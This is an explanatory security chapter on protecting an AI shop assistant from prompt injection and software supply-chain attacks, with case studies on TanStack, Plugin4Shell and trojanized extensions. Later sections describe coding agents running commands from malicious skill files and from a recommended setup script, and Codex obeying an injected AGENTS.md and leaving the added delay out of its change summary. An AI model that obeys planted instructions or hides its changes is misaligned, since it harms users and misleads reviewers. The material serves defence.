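*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack by whether an agent's behaviour is authorised in its context. This depends on whether the agent may pursue the task, whether each action serves that task, whether the instructions came from an authenticated source, and whether information goes only where permissions allow. An indirect prompt injection occurs when an instruction from an unauthenticated source leads to an action that doesn't serve the user's task. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, the oven temperature in the recipe is a legitimate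 instruction, even though nobody has authenticated the website. If a user asks for a summary of customer emails and one of them tells the agent to send out all the customer data, that instruction is an injection. A filter that checks only the words can't distinguish legitimate instructions from attacks, because the same words can be legitimate in one task and an attack in another.

This is enough to judge most steps in the printer guide. Choosing a label size serves the setup, but emailing the customer list to the manufacturer does not. A step that creates an administrator account for the manufacturer's support team is harder to judge, because someone could argue that it also serves the setup.

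An example in the paper shows that the definition needs tightening. A recipe website contains a line telling the agent which payment card to use for the ingredients. Siu and colleagues call this a violation because only the user may choose the card, even though paying serves the task. Yet their formula accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the task, so the website could choose the card. The shop would face the same problem if a customer asked for her refund on a different card, because paying refunds is part of the task but she has no authority over where the money goes. The definition must depend on whether the writer has authority over that particular choice, which the shop's map records for each text.

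Authorisation in context is also harder to apply because it requires knowing which text caused an action, and Siu and colleagues present this as an ideal that real defences can only approximate. The stricter rule against obeying data requires knowing only where each text came from. The shop can use that rule for customers' emails, where it loses almost nothing, and keep authorisation in context for guides and help articles that the assistant is supposed to follow.

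### What checks can do before the model reads an email

The shop can't validate the meaning of an email's body, but it can restrict nearly everything else about the message.

| What arrives | Check before the model reads it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Accept only photographs, judging by the file's contents and not its name; save each one as a new image file | Words visible in the photograph |
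| Long message | Pass anything over a set length to the employee | A short instruction |
| Formatted text | Convert to plain text and drop whatever a reader would not have seen | An instruction in plain sight |
| Invisible characters | Convert to a standard form and remove those that the language doesn't need | An instruction in ordinary letters |
| Order number | Require eight digits and an order placed from the sender's address | A message with a forged address |
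| Reason for return | Offer a fixed list of choices | A false reason |

Invisible characters let the model read text that the employee can't see. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes many characters that display as nothing. If the software removes them, an employee who checks a suspicious email sees the text that the model will get. It can't remove all of them, because Persian spelling and some emoji depend on invisible joining characters. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) describe attackers who switch scripts, characters or word boundaries to get past a filter while keeping the meaning. They recommend converting text to a standard form as one layer of defense among several.

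The length limit also controls spending, because companies usually pay for a model by the amount of text it processes. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list attacks meant only to exhaust a service or run up its owner's bill. The software should pass an email that exceeds the limit to a person rather than shorten it, since the second half of a complaint may reverse the first.

The strongest check is to replace free text with fixed choices. A returns form that takes an order number, an item from that order and one of five reasons has a grammar that defines every valid input. If the part of the assistant that handles refunds receives only those fields, the customer has nowhere to write an instruction. The delivery note could also become a menu, with entries such as "leave with a neighbour".

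The shop loses some information this way. A customer whose kettle gives off sparks may find that none of the five reasons fits, and the shop would want to know about the sparks. It could add a comments box and show the contents only to the employee. Many customers will still write ordinary emails. Simple code can find an eight-digit number in them, but choosing a reason from the list requires a model, and the software then has to check that the model's answer is on the list.

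### Lists of forbidden phrases

David C advises against relying on a list of suspicious phrases to block emails containing prompt injection, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. They can misspell a phrase, translate it, or make the same request politely and indirectly. Microsoft's filter was presumably more sophisticated than a list, but it still missed the EchoLeak email.

Such a list reverses the classical procedure. It defines bad emails and accepts the rest, while the returns form accepts only what fits its definition of a good order number. Developers fall back on the list because nobody can write a definition of a good email.

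The list also blocks honest customers. "Please ignore my previous email, I gave you the wrong order number" is a normal message to a shop, but it closely resembles the best-known attack phrase. If the developer removes that phrase from the list, crude attacks get through, but if she adds looser variants to catch misspellings, more customers get no reply.

A filter match can still be a reason to show an email to the employee before the assistant reads it. But the lack of a match is no evidence that an email is safe, so passing the filter shouldn't give the assistant any additional permissions.

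## Verifying signatures, pinned versions and build records

The shop can define the software it meant to install down to the last byte, although it can't define a good email. Its assistant depends on a lot of other people's code, including the library that connects to the payment company and perhaps some plugins from a marketplace. Before any of this code runs, the shop can check who released it and whether it has changed since. Each check establishes only a narrow fact, and people often conclude more from a pass than it supports.

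### How code signing works

Code signing relies on hashes and key pairs. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A key pair consists of a private key, which the publisher keeps secret, and a public key, which the publisher shares with everyone.

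1. The publisher computes the hash of the finished program.
2. She combines the hash with her private key to produce a signature. In RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key is a pair of numbers, n and e, and the private key is another number, d. Leaving out some padding, the signature is s = h^d mod n, where h is the hash and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n.
3. She ships the program with the signature and a certificate, which is a signed statement that this public key belongs to this publisher. The signer is a certificate authority, a company that checks publishers' identities.
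4. The customer's computer checks that an authority on its own list issued the certificate, that the certificate was in force when the publisher signed, and that the authority hasn't revoked it.
5. The computer hashes the program that arrived and compares the result with s^e mod n. If a single byte has changed, the two differ.

A forger would need d. The known ways of finding d from the public key involve factoring n, which has several hundred digits.

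If the check passes, someone with access to the publisher's private key signed exactly these bytes, but that person may have stolen the key. The customer also has to compare the name on the certificate with the publisher she expected, because a criminal who registers a company can get a certificate in that company's name.

### Pinning to a hash

A publisher signs every version she releases, good or bad. A customer who wants one particular version can pin it by recording its hash and refusing anything that doesn't match.

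Suppose the shop's developer reviews a payment library and her tools write its hash into a file in the shop's project. Whenever a computer installs the library, the installer hashes the copy that arrived, compares the result with the recorded hash and stops if they differ. This check works regardless of which server supplied the copy or who had access to that server. A version number gives weaker protection because it is only a label, which some systems let the publisher reuse for different code.

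Git, the program most developers use to keep the history of their code, identifies each saved snapshot, called a commit, by a 40-character hash. Marketplaces for coding agents pin plugins to commits.

The shop gets no security fixes for pinned software until somebody moves the pin, and then somebody has to repeat the review for the new code. Many tools also record the first hash automatically from whatever copy the server delivered, so if that copy was malicious, the tool will keep accepting it. A pin also doesn't cover anything the program downloads once it is running.

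### How build provenance works

A reviewer usually reads source code, but the shop installs a finished package, which an automatic process called a build produces from source code. Neither a signature nor a pin on the package shows which source it came from. Build provenance is a signed record of the source and build system used to make a piece of software.

Sigstore is a free public service for signing such records. In the example below, a project builds a package on GitHub Actions, GitHub's hosted build service, and publishes it on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages.

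1. GitHub issues the build job an identity token, a short-lived signed statement that names the project's repository and the workflow, which is the file that lists the build's steps.
2. The job creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the key to the workflow.
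3. The job signs a record containing the package's hash, the source commit and the build platform. It then discards the private key.
4. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log that accepts additions but no changes.
5. A customer who downloads the package hashes it, compares the hash with the record, and checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. She then has to compare the repository and workflow in the record with the ones she expected.

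This leaves no long-lived signing key to steal. npm also accepts an identity token as permission to publish, so the project needs no stored password. But as Appwrite, a software company, points out, the token does not prove that the code running in the job is trustworthy. Any code that runs in a job allowed to request a token may be able to publish.

The record is therefore only as good as the build system's protection against the code that it builds. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is an industry framework that grades this protection. Build Level 1 requires a provenance record. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform and an authenticated record. Level 3 adds isolation, which SLSA defines by what must be impossible:

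- One build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses.
- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- One build must not be able to persist in, or influence, the environment of the next.

At Level 2 the customer trusts every developer who can influence the build, while at Level 3 she trusts the platform. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own, so the customer also has to trust whoever controls that workflow.

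A stronger check is an independent rebuild, in which another party builds the same source on its own machines and compares the result with the published package. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code signature from the expected publisher | Someone with access to the publisher's key signed exactly these bytes | Whether a thief used the key; whether the code is safe |
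| Pinned hash, compared with the copy that arrived | These are the bytes whose hash somebody recorded | Whether anyone reviewed them; what the program downloads later |
| Pinned version requested, nothing compared on arrival | The installer asked for the right version | Which version it received |
| Valid provenance, any source | A build identity signed a record linking these bytes to the named source and build system | Whether that is the right project |
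| Valid provenance from the expected repository and workflow, Level 2 | The signer had the identity of the project's own build pipeline | Whether other code ran inside the pipeline or took its identity |
| The same, Level 3 | In addition, no other build tampered with this one, and its steps could not reach the signing key | Whether the source, its components or the declared settings are harmful |
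| Matching independent rebuild | The published bytes follow from the source | Whether the source is harmful |

None of these checks looks for known security holes in a package's components, which is the job of an audit based on a software bill of materials.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is an open-source project that makes libraries for web applications. One of its packages, @tanstack/react-router, had about 12.7 million downloads a week, according to NewMaxx's *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (2026). On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They did this by taking over the identity of TanStack's release job. TanStack's post-mortem, summarised in traeai's *Postmortem*, found that they had stolen no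 npm passwords or tokens.

They reached it by poisoning a build cache. A build may need hundreds of other packages, and downloading them every time is slow, so build platforms keep copies in a cache and restore them for later jobs. If outsiders can influence a job that writes to the cache, and a trusted job later reads from it, the outsiders choose part of what goes into the trusted build. The project's source code stays clean, so a reviewer who reads every change to it will find nothing. On a map like the shop's, the cache is another store that looks internal, though outsiders may be able to influence what is written to it.

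At TanStack, three assumptions failed in turn. The first was that measuring how proposed changes would affect package size was harmless, so the workflow that did this ran outsiders' code with the project's own rights. The release workflow shared a cache with that workflow and relied on its contents. The release job could also obtain an identity token, which only its publishing step was supposed to use. Code from the poisoned cache took the token from the job's memory and published directly to npm.

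All 84 versions carried cryptographically valid provenance. According to SLSA's analysis, the records correctly named the builder, repository, workflow and main branch, and were indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages. The details they recorded were accurate because TanStack's pipeline was running when the attackers published.

Several reports described the packages as carrying "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations", which would have meant that the framework's highest build level had failed. SLSA replied that the records were valid but the reports had the level wrong. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, which doesn't require isolation. A Level 3 platform would have prevented the outsiders' job from planting anything in the release job's cache, and the build's own steps from accessing the signing identity.

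SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but its reply is convincing because the attack broke every isolation rule that defines Level 3. SLSA also claims only that Level 3 would have blocked this route. The first mistake, running strangers' code with the project's rights, is outside SLSA's scope, and SLSA warns that attackers can use it in other ways, such as stealing publishing credentials.

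Customers had few ways to notice the attack. A policy that accepted only TanStack's own repository and workflow would have let the malicious versions through, though such a policy is still useful against impostors, who can't produce provenance from a repository they don't control. Requiring proof of source review wouldn't have helped either, because the malicious code came from the cache. An independent rebuild would have produced a different package, since the rebuilder doesn't share the cache. Customers who had pinned earlier versions were safe unless they updated their pins during the attack.

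TanStack could have noticed the compromise sooner. The malicious code broke the project's tests, so the release runs failed and skipped the normal publishing step, yet new packages appeared on npm. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published during failed runs would have exposed this within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the compromise from an outsider, according to the post-mortem quoted by devtake. Because other packages depended on the malicious versions, npm's rules prevented their immediate removal, and people could still download them for hours.

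The malicious code stole credentials and spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security company Socket traces the wider campaign to 29 April. Anyone who had installed an affected version had to replace every cloud, GitHub, npm and remote-login credential that version could access. TanStack has since stopped using the workflow trigger that ran outsiders' code with the project's own permissions, and it now pins third-party workflow steps to commit hashes.

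### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, can install plugins and skills. These add-ons contain code, instruction files or both, and normally run with the user's permissions. A later update can make a reviewed add-on malicious, so marketplaces pin each one to the commit that the reviewer read.

Two earlier investigations by AIR, an agent security company, suggest that the danger is real. In one, its researchers published a malicious skill that reached more than 26,000 agents. In the other, they found 925 skills already in use that had been hijacked from their maintainers through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. These are AIR's own counts, and it sells a marketplace meant to solve the problem.

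On 17 September 2026 AIR disclosed that coding agents could install code other than the commit to which a plugin was pinned. Its *Plugin4Shell* reports the same design error in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned commit but never checked that it had received it. A request for a commit hash can return a different commit because git can give other names priority, and whoever controls a plugin's repository chooses those names. The agent could then install unreviewed code and report a clean installation at the pinned commit.

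The fix is to add the missing comparison, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Plugin4Shell* as one line of code. After fetching the plugin, the agent identifies the commit it has and stops unless that commit matches the pin. A marketplace can't do this for the agent, because the plugin reaches the user's machine after the marketplace has done its part.

AIR found the flaw in May, built working demonstrations against all four agents and told the companies in June. As of 21 September 2026, their responses were as follows.

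- Anthropic had fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179.
- OpenAI had fixed Codex in version 0.146.0.
- Microsoft had not released a fix for GitHub Copilot.
- Google was retiring Gemini CLI and would not fix it, so existing installations stay vulnerable.

Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity, its newer agent. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, Antigravity doesn't have the pinning system the attack exploits. Unless it has another way to ensure that a plugin runs only reviewed code, its users also lack the protection a working pin would give.

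Copilot users can reduce the risk by installing only plugins hosted on GitHub, which doesn't allow the kind of name this form of the flaw requires. That doesn't help with Gemini CLI, where the flaw takes another form. Automatic updates make the problem worse. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so before the fixes, a swap could reach an already installed plugin without any user action the next time the marketplace moved its pin.

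AIR's new finding is that Plugin4Shell exposed even careful customers who used a trusted marketplace and relied on reviewed, pinned plugins. AIR calls it the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, but that somewhat overstates its novelty, since AIR's two earlier investigations also concerned how add-ons reach agents.

### The malicious Claude Code extension

In October 2026, attackers altered a copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension after its publisher had finished with it. The copy appeared in the extension marketplace for Cursor, a code editor. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the marketplace offered it on 29 October from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. At most 5,000 users were affected.

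Phorion's security advisory *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) describes code added to the front of an otherwise ordinary extension. The code ran with the user's permissions as soon as the editor loaded the file. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that only one file differed from the genuine package. The added code tried to give the attacker lasting remote login access, but this failed on most machines because turning on the login service required administrator rights, and the code also contained mistakes. It still installed the attacker's login key and a program that remained after the extension was removed, and it sent the attacker details of the machine.

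Early reports named Open VSX, a different marketplace, as the source, and OpenSourceMalware wondered whether someone had compromised a publisher's account at Anthropic. menow.fr's *Claude Code* notes that Phorion corrected the name of the marketplace on 31 October. Cursor said in a November update, quoted in Rojas's *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (2026), that the attacker had used a stolen credential to place the copies directly on the cache that served its marketplace. The breach began with an access key that Cursor had issued to a supplier, Fireworks AI, which exposed it. Anthropic told Microsoft that its own systems had not been breached, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026).

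At TanStack, the genuine pipeline produced the malicious packages, along with genuine build records. The altered extension came from outside Anthropic's pipeline, so an Anthropic signature would not have matched it. That mismatch protects users only if the editor checks the signature against a key it already holds. If the editor gets both the extension and the expected hash from the same marketplace, an attacker who controls the marketplace can replace both.

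Cursor also published hashes so that companies could search for the malicious copies. Its first notice listed two, both for version 2.1.313. The Japanese edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, which Cursor corrected on 30 October, adds version 2.1.312, reassigns one of the original hashes to it and lists two new hashes for 2.1.313. A company that had searched only for the first pair could have missed copies with the new ones. A list of bad hashes has the same weakness as a list of forbidden phrases, since a copy that differs by one byte gets through. Pinning avoids this weakness because it accepts only the approved copy.

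### Instruction files and text that arrives later

A signature shows who signed a file and that the file has not changed since, and this works for instruction files as it does for any other. A skill that passes the checks is the one that its publisher signed or that the shop approved, but whether an agent can safely obey it depends on what it says and what the agent can do. For example, the shop might pin a skill for handling returns that tells the assistant to look up the current delivery rules on a courier's web page. The skill's hash will still match even if the courier changes the page.

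The shop should still pin the texts it writes itself. The software could load a help article or the developer's instructions only if the text's hash is on a list that a named employee approved. If an intruder then altered a sentence, the hash would no longer match, and the assistant would stop rather than follow the altered text. If the employee approves an article that contains a mistake, the assistant will keep relying on the mistake.

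Many customers' mail providers also sign outgoing messages with DKIM, a standard that lets the receiving server confirm which domain signed a message and that the signed parts haven't changed. This makes addresses harder to forge, but an email containing an injected instruction will still pass the check if the customer who wrote it sends it through her own provider. Copilot was genuine Microsoft software throughout EchoLeak, and the shop's assistant could likewise pay an improper refund even when every signature and pin on its server is valid.

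## Auditing dependencies and keeping a software bill of materials

A component can come from the right publisher, match its pin and still contain a security flaw that its developers missed. When someone discloses the flaw, the shop has to know whether it uses that component. The shop may never have chosen it, because its payment library brings in other libraries, which bring in more. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of all the components in a piece of software, and a dependency audit compares that list with public databases of known flaws.

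### What an SBOM records

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, worked with agencies from 13 other countries on a common baseline. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaces a US list from 2021. The table applies the new list's component fields to an invented library that converts formatted emails to plain text.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Producer | The Flattener Project |
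| Name | html-flattener |
| Version | 2.0.4 |
| Identifier | pkg:npm/html-flattener@2.0.4 |
| Hash and hash algorithm | 64 hexadecimal digits; SHA-256 |
| Licence | MIT |
| Dependency relationship | mail-connector 3.1.0 includes it |

The identifier is a package URL, which puts the registry, name and version in one line so a program can look up the component.

An SBOM also records who made it, when, with which tool, and at what stage of development. The stage matters because a list made from source code before the build can miss components that the build adds. The author signs the list, but the signature doesn't show that the list is complete. If a value is missing, the author has to state whether it is unknown or withheld.

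Two widely used formats are SPDX, which began as a way to track software licences, and CycloneDX, which came from the security community. Both can now hold all the fields above, and CISA advises organisations to accept either.

An SBOM should include the components of components, at every level. If the list is complete and a component with a newly reported flaw isn't on it, the owner can conclude that the flaw doesn't affect her. But TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out that the guidance gives her no way to check for gaps. Code copied from another project is easy to miss because no package file lists it. CISA suggests listing such code as if it were a separate component.

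### How an audit finds known flaws

1. A tool takes each component's identifier from the SBOM and searches one or more vulnerability databases for it.
2. It compares the component's version with the range that the database gives for each flaw, for example "from 2.0.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.5".
3. It reports every match, usually with a severity score and the first version that contains a fix.
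4. Somebody works out whether the flaw matters in this application, and then upgrades the component, removes it or records why no action is necessary.

The shop should repeat the first three steps every day, even if its software hasn't changed, because the databases keep changing. The tool matches libraries by name, so if a database lists a library under a different identifier, the tool finds nothing, and the result looks the same as if the library had no known vulnerabilities.

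The severity score describes the flaw in general, so the fourth step often takes the most work. A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement records the outcome in a form that tools can read. It lists a product, a flaw and one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. For "not affected", the author also gives a reason, such as that the program never runs the flawed code. The audit tool can then stop repeating the same alert daily.

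### A dependency tree with three problems

Suppose the shop's assistant has six components, all invented.

```
shop-assistant 4.2.0
├── mail-connector 3.1.0
│   └── html-flattener 2.0.4
├── payment-connector 7.5.1
│   └── archive-packer 1.8.0
└── order-search 5.0.2
    └── date-phrases 0.9.7
```

The audit reports a flaw in html-flattener. Certain formatting in an email makes the library read a file from the server and insert its contents into the text. Anyone can email the shop, and the assistant passes every message through this library, so an outsider can exploit the flaw. Version 2.0.5 fixes the flaw, and the developer can install it at once because mail-connector accepts any version of html-flattener that starts with 2.0.

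The audit also reports a flaw in archive-packer that lets a malicious archive place files outside the intended folder when the library unpacks it. But payment-connector uses the library only to pack monthly statements into archives for storage, and the developer confirms that nothing in the application calls the unpacking function. She writes a VEX statement with the status "not affected" and the reason that the vulnerable code is not in the execution path.

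Her statement holds only for these versions, and she has to withdraw it if payment-connector 7.6 starts to unpack files from the payment company. It also depends on the shop's assistant having no tool for running code that the model writes. An agent with such a tool could call any function installed on the machine, and a customer's email might lead it to call this one.

The audit reports nothing about date-phrases, the most dangerous of the three. This morning an intruder took over its maintainer's account and published version 0.9.7, which steals credentials, and the developer rebuilt the assistant at noon. The SBOM lists the correct name, version and hash, but no database includes the release because nobody has reported it yet. Once the developer has upgraded html-flattener and filed her VEX statement, the audit shows no open problems even though the malicious code is running.

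Two days later, somebody reports the release. The shop uses its saved SBOMs to find, within minutes, every system that included it, so it knows which credentials to replace. A rule against installing any release less than a week old would have prevented the infection, but it would also have delayed html-flattener 2.0.5. The developer needs an exception for security fixes, and she has to read those releases more carefully because nobody else has had time to.

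### What EU and US rules require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) obliges a manufacturer to put an SBOM in the technical documentation of every product with digital elements. Under Annex I, the SBOM must be in a common machine-readable format and cover at least the top-level dependencies. The shop's top-level dependencies are the two connectors and order-search, so an SBOM could meet the legal minimum and still omit all three problem components, which are lower in the tree.

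As adopted in 2024, the EU regulation applies this duty from 11 December 2027, so manufacturers are still preparing for it in late 2026. The regulation covers products that manufacturers place on the market. A company that builds an assistant only for its own staff is not placing a product on the market, though its suppliers may be.

US law imposes no general duty to produce an SBOM, and CISA writes that its minimum elements create no new requirements. An Office of Management and Budget memorandum of 23 January 2026 allows federal agencies to require software producers by contract to supply a current SBOM on request. According to TechInformed, agencies don't have to use these terms. If they use them for a cloud platform, they should ask for an SBOM covering the software running in production. Some sectors have stricter rules. Since 2023, for instance, federal law has required an SBOM from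 manufacturers who apply to sell internet-connected medical devices.

### The texts that an SBOM leaves out

Changing one sentence in the developer's instructions can alter the assistant's behaviour more than replacing a library, but an ordinary SBOM lists the library and not the instructions. It usually also omits tool descriptions, instruction files and the help articles the assistant retrieves. CISA permits an SBOM to exclude files that aren't code, though the SBOM may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. The shop can therefore list its instruction files, but people who receive an SBOM can't assume that it lists such files.

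Scanners have a similar gap. *SkillGate* (2026) notes that malicious skill files are plain Markdown and get past tools such as Semgrep and Snyk, which look for problems in source code.

Company habits make this worse. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that engineers at Transurban, a toll-road company where two of the researchers work, find skills in public marketplaces, get them along with open-source projects they clone, or copy them from a colleague's project. The engineers trust these files as much as the project's own code, but the files rarely go through the dependency scans or reviews the company requires for libraries.

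### Koi's count of malicious skills

ClawHub is a public marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to their email, calendars and chats. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills on it and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) attributes 335 of them to a single campaign. They looked like ordinary tools with professional documentation, but the listed prerequisites included installing another program, which stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and private files.

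An SBOM tool would probably have missed that program, because such tools read the files where packages formally declare their dependencies, and the attackers had declared this one in an English sentence. Two of the other six skills hid a backdoor in the middle of working code, where it ran during a normal search. Koi suggests that the attackers expected reviewers to focus on installation steps.

The 12% is a share of listings and doesn't measure how many people installed the malicious skills. Many of those skills were near-copies whose names had different random endings. By 16 February 2026 Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the share had fallen to under 8%. A larger study by Liu and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite, covered 98,380 skills from community registries and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. The two studies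 looked at different collections, and Liu and colleagues counted a skill only after checking its behaviour, which may explain much of the difference. Koi sells products for finding malicious skills, but it published the names of all 341, so others can check its work.

### How agents respond to a malicious skill

Yang and colleagues tested what agents do with files like the ones Koi found attackers had published. They took 471 commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library that security teams use to imitate real intrusions. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 skill files, each presenting its command as a required setup step. The researchers then put one file at a time into a project and asked a coding agent to build a simple web application there.

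Gemini CLI accepted the instruction in 95.5–96.1% of completed runs and Qwen Code in 71.6–74.0%. The lower figure in each range is the majority vote of three language models that judged the transcripts, and the higher figure adds clear cases that the vote missed. The agents explicitly recognised a threat in only 1.99% of all 5,629 completed runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the setup step or mentioned it and moved on. Qwen Code also declined 74 times because the step was unrelated to building a web application, but Gemini CLI never declined for that reason.

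"Accepted" means that the agent said it would run the command. The researchers confirmed that a command was executed in only one of the 5,629 runs. They attribute this to their test setup, which stopped each agent after 120 seconds and restricted what it could write. That explanation is plausible, but how many of the commands would have worked remains unknown. Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, a practitioner's blog post, repeats the figures as exploitation rates without this caveat.

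The result for Qwen Code is also less certain than the narrow range suggests. The agent often mentioned the setup step without clearly committing to it, so the three judges' individual votes would have given very different rates of 94.8%, 72.3% and 22.4%. One researcher labelled a sample of transcripts without seeing the votes, which gave an estimate of 70.9%, plus or minus about five points.

Yang and colleagues interpret their rates as a lower bound, since real attackers could disguise a command better. But the test also made it easy for the agents to comply. The agents could act without approval, and the request told them to look at the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without asking. An agent that has to ask first might do better, if the person reads the question before answering.

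The command was plainly visible in these files, so a reviewer who knew what it did would have rejected most of them, but the agents reviewed them poorly.

### Instructions that appear after the review

A team could review every instruction file in a project and still have a dependency add a new one before the coding agent starts work. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's security team wrote a malicious library and used it in a small program. They asked OpenAI's Codex to change the program's greeting. During the build, the library's code checked that it was running inside Codex's environment and wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project. Codex followed the file as project guidance. It added a five-minute delay to the program and omitted the delay from its summary of the changes.

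NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August OpenAI replied that the attack doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and that it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since the attacker already has code running in the build. That code could have inserted the delay into the program directly.

The agent can help hide the attack, though, because the delay arrives as part of Codex's own work, with a summary that a busy reviewer may trust. The attacker can also describe the changes in general terms in the instruction file and leave the agent to fit them to each program. Reviewers therefore have reason to check the changes themselves and not just the summary, but the first defence is still to keep the malicious library out.

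A list made before the build would not have included this instruction file. The software can catch it by comparing each instruction file with the approved list just before the agent loads it, and refusing any file that is new or altered.

In August 2026, Underhill (2026) reported in *Black Hat 2026* that researchers at Novee had used a writable AGENTS.md file to carry an attacker's instructions from one stage of an automated Codex workflow to the next. OpenAI then separated the stages in its own project and documented the file as an untrusted input. This is consistent with OpenAI's earlier reply, because the attacker in NVIDIA's test already had code running in the build, while the attacks Novee studied could start from an entry in a public issue tracker, without that access.

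*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a project built by Mozilla's security research network, 0DIN, with the harmful code stored outside the project. A developer asks Claude Code to get the project running. The program stops with an error message that recommends a setup command, and the agent runs that command as a routine repair. The setup script fetches a value from a DNS record that the attacker controls and executes it. In the demonstration, this gave the attacker remote control of the machine with the developer's permissions.

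The script contained a line that ran whatever an outsider supplied, which reviewers have long treated as dangerous. Hall and Engelbrecht write that the project contained no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch the attack. The fetched command was indeed stored outside the project, where the attacker could replace it at any time, but a scanner could still have a rule to flag lines like the one that ran it. The agent had no such rule. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including what its scripts fetch.

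### Bills of materials for AI systems

Governments have started to extend SBOMs to applications that contain models. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI", which supplement those for an ordinary SBOM. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the document groups the new elements into seven clusters, which cover the SBOM itself, the system as a whole, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

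Such a list would be useful to the shop. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) mentions the model's lineage, how its developer trained it, where the datasets came from, and which controls address prompt injection. If researchers found a hidden fault in a particular model, the shop could check whether its supplier had built on that model.

None of the seven clusters is devoted to the texts that direct an agent while it works. The shop could record under security that it filters emails for injected instructions, but that entry wouldn't show which version of the returns skill was in use on Tuesday. The shop would have to fit its prompts and instruction files into one of the broader clusters or keep its own entries. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency, says to expect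 revisions to the guidance as the technology develops.

### An entry for an instruction file

The shop can use SPDX or CycloneDX now, because both allow entries for single files, with extra notes. Daniel Vaughan recommends recording each plugin's source, version, commit hash, declared tools and network destinations. The shop's entry for its returns skill could also name the people responsible and the conditions under which they approved it.

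| Field | Entry for the returns skill |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain to the assistant how to handle a return |
| Writer | The head of customer support |
| Source | The shop's own project folder |
| Version and hash | Version 14; SHA-256 hash of the whole skill folder |
| Reviewer | The assistant's developer, with the date |
| Model used in testing | The model's name and exact version |
| Permitted tools | Order search and replies; no refunds |
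| Outside material it loads | The courier's page of delivery rules |
| Other software it asks for | None |

A reviewer who filled in the last two rows by reading the files would have exposed the ClawHavoc skills and Mozilla's project. The supplier's description isn't enough, because an attacker can write anything there. The hash covers the whole folder because a skill may include scripts as well as text.

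A skill's list of permitted tools restricts nothing unless the software enforces it, and enforcement is difficult when several skills share one session. According to Vaughan, version 0.147.0 of Codex's command-line program set permissions for the whole session, so an untrusted plugin had the same permissions as a trusted one in that session. He suggests running trusted and untrusted plugins in separate sessions.

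The entry should include the model's version because a new model may interpret the same instructions differently. For example, the sentence "offer a refund when the customer is clearly entitled to one" may lead a new model to pay refunds that the old one would have passed to the employee. A review of code stays valid longer because a programming language has fixed rules. Whenever the shop changes models, it should test its instruction files again, even if their hashes match.

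### Which texts the shop can review in advance

The shop can treat a text like code if it has the final wording before the assistant reads it and can block any later change.

| Text | Review in advance | What the inventory can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | Yes, every version | Writer, reviewer and hash |
| Tool descriptions | Yes, if the software compares them with the approved copy each time it loads them | Supplier, reviewer and hash |
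| Instruction files | Yes, including their scripts | The full entry above |
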